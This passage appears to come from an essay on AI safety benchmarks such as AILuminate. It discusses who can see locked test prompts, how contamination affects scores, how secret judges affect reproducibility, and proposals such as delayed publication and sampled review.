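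MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, as evidence that AILuminate will last. BenchRisk gives AILuminate a longevity score of 75 out of 100, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks it covers. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but the appendix to the *AILuminate* paper contains what appears to be an early version of it. The score is weak evidence because the benchmark and the framework seem to have developed together. MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate will degrade too, and it has been building a system to replace degraded prompts throughout 2026.

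### Who can still see the scenarios

A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt testers send to it, so a locked test set is no longer secret from that developer after its first use. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their models to Arena through their own APIs can collect all the prompts their models receive. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers can get only 20% of that data from Arena, on request. Testers can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the developers of those models never see the prompts. Reusing a test over several rounds will therefore favour developers of closed models.

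*AILuminate* lists the exposure of test prompts to developers among its failure modes, and one remedy it mentions is confirming with a developer's engineers that they won't record the prompts. MLCommons also signs agreements with developers so that their abuse filters don't block thousands of harmful requests. A developer may be able to identify the test traffic from such an agreement, and could then log the prompts or give them special treatment. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens.

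The safest rule is to treat a locked scenario as exposed to a developer once it has passed through that developer's servers. The testers can then move it to the development part and draw new ones for the next model. They should also test all developers within a few days of each other, so that nobody can release an updated model trained on the prompts before the round ends. Another option for closed models is to run the weights on a computer that neither side controls alone, but developers would have to trust its security.

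Funders and partners may also have access. Nvidia, for example, may be able to see the benchmarks it is developing with Gray Swan. MLCommons wants volunteers from its member organisations to write prompts, and some of them may work for companies it tests. Having more writers makes the prompts more varied but leaks more likely. Testers can reduce this risk by showing writers only their own prompts and by excluding from a company's score any prompts its staff wrote.

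### Secrecy and reproducibility

Outsiders can't check whether a locked set contains harmless requests labelled as harmful, like the dating-app question among the jailbreak prompts, or scenarios that happen to suit one developer. MLCommons also keeps the exact composition of its judge secret, so that nobody can install the judge as a filter and get a perfect score. *AILuminate* reports that judge error is the largest source of error its developers have observed, and readers can't measure it.

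In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a scientific failure as well as a lack of openness. They describe an "evidential inversion" in which the claims with the largest consequences are the hardest to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but when a developer reports that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it rarely publishes the protocol or the threshold. They also cite a transparency index that found no major developer adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

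The overlap between training and test data is also the best argument for keeping test sets secret. ISED agrees that openness should be the default, but it recommends withholding dangerous content, successful attack methods, and test sets that could contaminate training data. It proposes that testers withhold a large share of every benchmark, because developers can generate training data from whatever testers publish. How large that share should be is an open question.

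Vishwarupe and colleagues accept some secrecy and propose three tiers of disclosure. Public claims come with the prompts, code and scoring rules needed to rerun the test. Controlled claims cover material that is too risky to publish but can be examined by a confidential panel or approved auditors. If even confidential review is impossible, the result can serve as context, but not as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

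Their conditions for confidentiality cover misuse, security, privacy and legal risk, but not contamination. A locked set of questions about bias would be harmless to publish, so it would fall into the public tier and become useless for ranking the next generation of models. The public tier allows substitutes for the original dataset, so testers could publish the development part instead. A better solution would be to add contamination as a fifth reason for confidentiality, but only while the test is in use.

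Delayed publication largely meets the demands for both secrecy and outside checking. Testers publish the method, the judge's error rates and the development part immediately, then release the locked scenarios and all the answers when they retire the scenarios. Anyone can then check the file against its hash and recalculate the ranking. Readers have to wait, perhaps until the tested models are out of date, but knowing that the scenarios will become public gives testers a strong reason to write them carefully.

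In the meantime, independent reviewers can check a random sample of the locked scenarios. If they read 100 and find no faulty ones, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3% of all the locked scenarios are faulty. Scenarios about biological or chemical weapons can never be published, so a second institute with its own secure facilities should rerun the whole comparison for those. If only one organisation can check a ranking, the ranking supports only the claim that the organisation obtained those results.
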